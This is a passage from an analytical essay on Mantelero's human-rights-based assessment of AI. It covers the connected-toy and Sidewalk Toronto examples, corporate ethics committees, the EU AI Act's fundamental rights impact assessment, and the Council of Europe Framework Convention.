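They are also wary of averaging the results. An average treats all rights as equally important, which they call "somewhat imprecise", so they prefer a chart with a separate axis for each right, from which designers can see which risk to tackle first. The 2018 article suggests a stronger objection. In it, Mantelero contrasts rights-based assessments with those that weigh risks against benefits, and quotes the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which rejects offsetting harm to one human right with a positive contribution elsewhere.

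Even so, Mantelero and Esposito do not rule out a combined score. They note that several proposed AI laws used a single risk scale, and they give the doll a combined score, which falls from between medium and high to between medium and low. A reader who saw only the first score would not know that the risk to privacy was high.

### Questions for the second assessment

In their rights assessment, Mantelero and Esposito considered it proportionate for parents to review the recordings, given the children's age. But a child may tell the doll a secret in confidence, and a company can reasonably ask whether it should sell a toy that lets parents hear it. Mantelero leaves this kind of question to ethics. Another could be how far a toy should promote its own brand. Mattel said it would not use the conversations to advertise to children, but Mantelero and Esposito cite research suggesting that the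 doll's lines encouraged children to adopt the brand's identity.

The division is harder to maintain for freedom of thought. Mantelero and Esposito rated the gravity of that risk low because they considered the value-laden lines "not particularly controversial". Some parents might see the line about motherhood as a harmless compliment, others as a gender stereotype. The Norwegian version of the app for Cayla, another connected doll, blocked words including "homosexual" and "atheism", presumably because someone thought them unsuitable for children. Assessors cannot rate such choices without judging a community's values, so they do some of the ethical work within the HRIA. Keeping the stages apart is still useful in practice because it makes assessors name the right at risk before they turn to wider objections.

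The larger example is Sidewalk Toronto. In 2017 Waterfront Toronto, a public corporation, hired Sidewalk Labs, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, to plan a district on the city's waterfront. The plan used data in transport, construction, social services and local government. Assessors conducting a separate human rights impact assessment (HRIA) for each service might find every one acceptable and miss the effect of giving one company an overview of them all. For such projects Mantelero and Esposito want an additional, integrated HRIA by independent assessors, with interviews and published results.

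A district like this could comply with human rights law, but its residents would still have to decide how much of daily life they want to digitise in return for promised efficiency, which the HRIA cannot settle. Sidewalk Labs proposed an Urban Data Trust to approve the collection and use of data, with a board of five that included one community representative. That seat did not resolve an objection from one of the critics Mantelero and Esposito cite, who said that the company had devised the arrangement without a collective process.

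### Choosing the experts

HRESIA committees could face the same difficulty. In the 2018 article, Mantelero asks for members with expertise in law, ethics, sociology and the field concerned. A company may set up its own committee or use an external one, and small firms may share one. Members must have no conflicts of interest and must document how they reach their decisions. People whose data is involved could ask a data protection authority to investigate a committee's failings, but the authority would not approve the members beforehand, so companies would often choose the experts who assess them.

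Mantelero's criticism of official ethics groups also applies to companies' own committees. He and Esposito observe that the choice of members, the time they have and the choice of rapporteur all influence the result. The European Commission's expert group had a business majority and only three academics with a background in ethics. A company's own committee would probably be no more balanced unless someone else appointed it.

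The committee also has to decide whose values represent the community. It may recommend consulting the people affected, or organisations that work with them if direct consultation would put them at risk. Mantelero sees participation as a way to find issues that the company has overlooked, but he recognises that people sorted into groups by an algorithm may not know that they belong to one or who else does. Progressive's night drivers, for example, would have been difficult to consult. If the people consulted disagree, the 2018 model has no rule for choosing between them.

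### When the committee says no

The committee's opinions are not binding, so a company may go ahead with a lawful system even if the committee objects. Under the 2018 model, the entire assessment is voluntary. Mantelero had earlier proposed a compulsory version, but businesses considered it too burdensome, and discussions at the Council of Europe also showed how difficult a mandatory ethical and social assessment would be. He hoped companies would adopt the voluntary one where customers cared about ethics, as with healthcare or children's products, and that it might give them a competitive advantage.

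Mantelero defends HRESIA against the possible charge that it is paternalistic because it discourages uses of data that some people would happily accept. He argues that people often have too little information or too few alternatives to choose freely, which justifies a slightly paternalistic approach. He also points out that HRESIA is voluntary, so companies remain free to decide.

However, a company can cite a favourable opinion to defend its decisions and disregard an unfavourable one. Mantelero wants the results made public, with confidential details in a separate annex, but a company that has volunteered for an assessment can presumably keep an embarrassing one to itself. In the EU, a negative opinion from a medical ethics committee can stop a clinical trial, but the committee in HRESIA has no such power.

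The second stage therefore has the same enforcement weakness as the charters. This weakness matters less if the first stage is compulsory, because a company that ignores its ethics committee must still respect people's rights. Mantelero and Esposito call an HRIA a necessary requirement for AI, which goes further than the voluntary model of 2018. A committee's reasoned opinion on one product is also harder to dismiss than a general commitment to fairness.

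If the ethical verdict were binding, a committee could prohibit a lawful product because it offended local values, and a majority's values may be hostile to a minority's rights. A legislature that gave a committee this power would have to define the grounds for a prohibition and allow appeals, which would make the verdict closer to law than to the discretionary judgement Mantelero has in mind.

Cannataci, who wrote the foreword to *Beyond Data*, thinks HRESIA "promises to be a better start than most". He encouraged Mantelero to develop it, so he is not a neutral judge, but he acknowledges that the book cannot prove the model useful for every kind of AI. He suggests harder tests, including autonomous weapons, job losses and robots that care for elderly people.

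## What European lawmakers adopted and how Mantelero judged it, 2021 to 2026

While Mantelero was finishing the 2022 book, the European Commission and the Council of Europe were both preparing binding rules for AI. In the book he distinguishes three ways to base such rules on human rights:

- Lawmakers can draw common principles from existing treaties and adapt them to AI, as in the roadmapping method. Mantelero thinks this suits international rules, because national laws differ so much.
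- They can require a risk assessment that looks at the rights each system may affect. He saw the Council of Europe moving this way.
- They can treat AI as a product. The law then lists the dangerous kinds in advance, and manufacturers check that their systems conform to set requirements before selling them. The Commission took this route when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and made the checks cover fundamental rights (the EU's name for the rights in its Charter) as well as health and safety.

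A law can combine all three. But neither body started from common principles, the approach Mantelero had worked out for CAHAI.

### The regulatory paradox

Mantelero calls the outcome a "regulatory paradox". Europe had put general legal principles, such as privacy and non-discrimination, into non-binding ethics guidelines, but its draft binding laws covered bans, risk management and conformity checks without a framework of principles. He thought the problem was worse in the EU's drafts than in the Council of Europe's.

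Principles matter most in cases that the drafters did not foresee. Under the GDPR, for example, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose cannot freely reuse it for another, even with technology that did not exist when the EU passed the law. The 2021 proposal imposed detailed duties on the makers of listed systems but very few on anyone else.

Mantelero expected later laws to fill the gap, as they had in data protection. The first data protection laws, from around 1970, set procedural safeguards because people feared large databases, and later generations of laws added fuller principles and rights. He later added that lawmakers imposed strict liability for industrial accidents only once safety measures had become cheaper, and put heavier duties on internet companies only after a few platforms had become dominant. These cases make a second generation of AI law plausible,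 but they don't show when it will come or whether it will be based on human rights.

### Objections to the 2021 proposal

The proposal banned a few uses of AI and applied most of its requirements to high-risk systems. These were either parts of products already covered by safety rules, such as machinery and toys, or systems used in eight listed areas. Some other systems had to meet transparency requirements, and the rest were covered only by voluntary codes of conduct.

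Mantelero objected that a closed list would always lag behind the technology, even if the Commission could update it. The list also gave companies a reason to argue that their product fell just outside a category. The GDPR instead makes each organisation judge the risk of its own data processing, and lists high-risk cases only as examples. Legislators soon had to add rules for large language models while negotiating the Act, which gave some support to the objection that a list would lag.

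He also questioned the requirement that any remaining risk be "acceptable". The term comes from product safety law, which tolerates small risks from a product's normal use. For fundamental rights, lawyers ask whether a restriction is proportionate. The proposal did not define acceptable risk or give a method for measuring it. Mantelero concluded that a high risk to even one right should make the whole system high-risk. Under that rule, Hello Barbie would have been high-risk before its redesign, despite the lower combined score he and Esposito had given it.

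The proposal also placed few duties on the organisations that use AI, which the final Act calls deployers. Mantelero's example is a platform for participatory democracy. Its developer can test the software but can't foresee whether a city will choose settings that shut out some of its residents. The proposal didn't give the residents a part in the assessment either.

### What the final Act changed

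The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It met one of these objections in part and left the others largely unanswered:

| Objection to the 2021 proposal | Position in the final Act |
|---|---|
| Closed list of high-risk uses | The list remains. A provider can exempt a listed system that it judges to pose no significant risk. |
| "Acceptable" risk | The term remains. |
| Few duties for deployers | Some deployers must assess the impact on fundamental rights. |
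| Little participation | Deployers have no duty to consult the people affected when they make this assessment, though a recital suggests involving them. |

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the new assessment applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who may be harmed and how, how people will oversee the system, and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must complete the assessment before first using the system and send the results to the national market surveillance authority. In similar cases, it can rely on an earlier assessment.

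The European Parliament's 2023 version would have required nearly all deployers of listed high-risk systems to make the assessment, except those running critical infrastructure. Larger deployers would also have had to involve representatives of the people affected and give them six weeks to respond. The final text narrowed the scope and dropped the consultation. A private company that uses AI to screen job applicants will normally fall outside Article 27, although the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The software's provider must still manage risks to fundamental rights, but it may know little about how that company hires.

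Two other provisions come closer to what Mantelero derived from the treaties in 2020. The Act bans software that uses only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban goes further than Mantelero, who had asked only for careful consideration of such tools. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a listed high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects them.

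The paradox remains in the final law because legislators kept the 2019 ethics principles in a recital, an introductory passage that explains an EU law but creates no duties of its own. There they recall the expert group's seven principles, describe them as non-binding, and encourage developers to apply them where possible and to use them in codes of conduct.

Parliament had tried to resolve it by moving the expert group's principles into the binding text. Mantelero thought most of them repeated existing law and that the aim of benefiting "all human beings" was unrealistic, because many legitimate uses of AI leave someone worse off. He gave more credit to the principles on transparency and technical robustness. He would have preferred principles on public participation in design and on public debate about whether to use AI at all. He thought little was lost when the final text left out Parliament's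 list.

### A "realpolitik compromise"

Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, calls the law a "realpolitik compromise". He wrote most of the chapter in August 2023 and added an epilogue on the final Act. He explains the compromise partly by the EU's economic position. The EU has limited money for AI and few strong companies of its own, so it relies mainly on regulation to influence an industry that foreign firms dominate. But strict rules might hold back the European firms it hopes to develop. He concludes that legislators settled for minimal consistency with fundamental rights in exchange for the expected benefits of AI.

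He contrasts this with the GDPR, which he thinks keeps data processing off the market if a high risk to rights remains. That overstates the difference, because the supervisory authority may forbid the processing after the required consultation, but the ban isn't automatic. The comparison is stronger on method, since data protection authorities could draw on decades of practice with privacy assessments, while rights assessments for AI were new.

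Mantelero also finds that the Act's three kinds of assessment are poorly coordinated. The Commission assesses whole categories of AI when it amends the high-risk list. Providers check individual systems, largely against technical standards. Deployers then assess the system in its actual setting, with no standard to follow. A provider and a deployer could therefore examine the same system by different methods and reach conflicting results.

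He proposes a common set of criteria for all three, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. An EU supervisory body would turn these criteria into a method for assessing rights. Technical standards would cover only safety and security, because he thinks the European standards bodies lack experience with fundamental rights, work without much transparency and give business too much weight. Providers would make a first assessment and pass the information to deployers, who would add what they know about the setting.

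The chapter also adds to Mantelero's earlier case against offsetting risks to rights with benefits. In its voluntary framework for AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology encourages developers to consider both. Courts and legislatures also balance interests, but under public rules. Mantelero sees no democratic basis for a developer to decide which social benefits justify a risk to someone's rights.

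### The case for a product-safety law

A defender of the Act could reply that product rules are easier to enforce. An inspector can check whether a manufacturer has tested a system, kept records and provided for human oversight, and can order a dangerous product off the market before it has harmed many people. A duty to respect dignity may mean little until someone brings a case and a court decides it. Mantelero's own criticism of Parliament's principles as vague partly supports this reply.

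But the advantage is greater for safety than for rights. Most providers of systems on the high-risk list check their own conformity. A file may be complete and still contain a poor judgement about discrimination, and an inspector who knows machinery may not notice it. Principles and product rules can also work together, with the principles guiding what the checks should cover.

Another objection is that the Act could never have taken a rights-based approach, because the EU has no general power to legislate on human rights. The Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise rules for the internal market, though a few provisions rest on a separate power over data protection. On this view, rights can only enter the law as conditions for selling a product. Mantelero attributes the contrast with the GDPR chiefly to the immaturity of AI law and the AI industry, but legal powers probably also matter,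 since the GDPR rests on a treaty article specifically about data protection.

Even so, the legal basis does not account for all the Act's limits. The Act contains a right to an explanation, and Parliament proposed a much broader Article 27 on the same legal basis, so the narrow scope was largely a political choice.

### Article 27 in practice

Mantelero has since concentrated on making the assessment usable. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the origins of Article 27 and sets out the elements of a model template. He intends the template to be used beyond the cases Article 27 covers, including by lawmakers elsewhere. This fits his view that the Charter and national constitutions already impose a duty to protect fundamental rights, so deployers outside Article 27 still have reason to do an assessment. He adds that the assessment should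 influence the design rather than serve as a final check.

In January 2025 the Catalan data protection authority presented a model for such assessments, which it had developed with Mantelero and tested on uses of AI in education, employment, health and social care. The trials show that organisations can apply the approach to real systems, but those taking part had expert support that most deployers will not have.

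The official template could take a different form, because the Act requires the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire for deployers. Mantelero had criticised the long questionnaires in earlier models, such as the Dutch government's, because they raise awareness without measuring the impact on each right. He feared that the duty would become bureaucratic box-ticking.

Others share the concern. The Spanish consumer organisation CECU, in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, describing it as a self-assessment that requires little beyond submitting the completed template. Lasek-Markey and Hogan, in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (2025), count 23 rights that the Act identifies and argue that AI can affect other rights too. A deployer who works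 only from the Act's list may therefore overlook some of the rights at stake.

The Act as adopted in 2024 required deployers to make the Article 27 assessment from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for listed high-risk uses, including the assessment, to December 2027 at the latest.

### What CAHAI took from Mantelero's report

Mantelero's influence is easier to trace at the Council of Europe. CAHAI's *Feasibility Study* (2020) discusses his report on existing treaties and supports the report's conclusion that they do not always protect people adequately against the problems AI creates. The study also cites him on the variety of theories behind ethics guidelines, and cites his report, along with other expert reports, for gaps in the law on human oversight, technical robustness and transparency.

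CAHAI also adopted something close to contextualisation. It suggests turning the right to a fair trial into a right to examine and challenge evidence that comes from an AI system. Under its reading of non-discrimination, developers and deployers would have a duty to look for and reduce unjust bias throughout a system's life. Like Mantelero, it proposes binding general rules plus guidance for particular sectors. Mantelero was one influence among several, since other scholars had made similar proposals, including Yeung and colleagues, whom CAHAI cites.

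The study's own list of principles, however, came from Ienca and Vayena's mapping of ethics charters and from further discussion in the committee, according to a footnote. To give these principles legal force, CAHAI then linked them to rights in the European Convention and to duties for states. Mantelero had wanted to take the principles themselves from human rights treaties.

### The Framework Convention

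A successor committee negotiated the treaty. A January 2023 draft had six principles, most of which Mantelero thought merely restated existing law. The article on equality, for example, required states to ensure that AI respects equality but did not address what AI changes. He suggested the drafters could have adapted principles from the Oviedo Convention instead, as he had done with beneficence in 2020.

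The final text, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, covers much of the same ground as Mantelero's principles from 2020:

| Mantelero's principle (2020) | Framework Convention |
|---|---|
| Primacy of the human being | No direct equivalent, but an article on human dignity |
| Individual self-determination | Individual autonomy |
| Non-discrimination | Equality and non-discrimination |
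| Human oversight | Oversight suited to the context and risks |
| Transparency | Transparency, with notice and remedies in some cases |
| Public debate | Public discussion and consultation on important questions |
| Judicial independence | A general duty to protect it |
| Beneficence and equitable access to health care | No equivalent |
| Independent expert committees | No equivalent |

The treaty overlaps considerably with Mantelero's proposal but lacks its detailed half, the chapters on health, justice and other sectors. Its general principles oblige states to "adopt or maintain" measures but let them choose which. Some provisions are weaker, such as the one under which states promote reliability "as appropriate". States must report to a conference of the parties, but the treaty creates no court. Mantelero concludes that it provides no more robust or methodologically accurate answer than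 the AI Act. Its broad wording did make it easier for countries with very different laws, including the United States and Japan, to agree.

The treaty fully covers companies acting for public authorities. For other companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles or address the risks they create by different measures. Norway has chosen to apply the principles, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply the principles through the AI Act, according to its declaration in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty register. This human rights treaty will therefore operate for private firms in the EU mainly through the product-safety law that Mantelero criticises, though the EU notes that its other laws may contribute.

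States need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although they must still follow international human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all. CAHAI had suggested a narrower rule that allowed exceptions for national security only if they were lawful and necessary in a democratic society. Mantelero had wanted governments to report regularly on their use of AI in intelligence and security, but the treaty does not require this of states that use the exemption.

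The treaty also requires states to have risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law assessed, but doesn't prescribe a method. The Council of Europe's method, HUDERIA, is non-binding guidance that its AI committee adopted in November 2024. It combines analysis of the system's context, consultation with those affected, risk assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. Mantelero had doubted the idea from the start. An assessor can examine how a system affects the right to vote or to receive varied information, but he thinks democracy as a whole is too broad to measure. He also criticised an early version by the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, for adding unlike quantities together and for using the total number of people affected instead of their share of those concerned.

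The treaty does not bind anyone yet. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states, and enters into force at least three months later. On 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a Council of Europe member state, so all three member-state ratifications were still missing, and the waiting period rules out entry into force before 2027.
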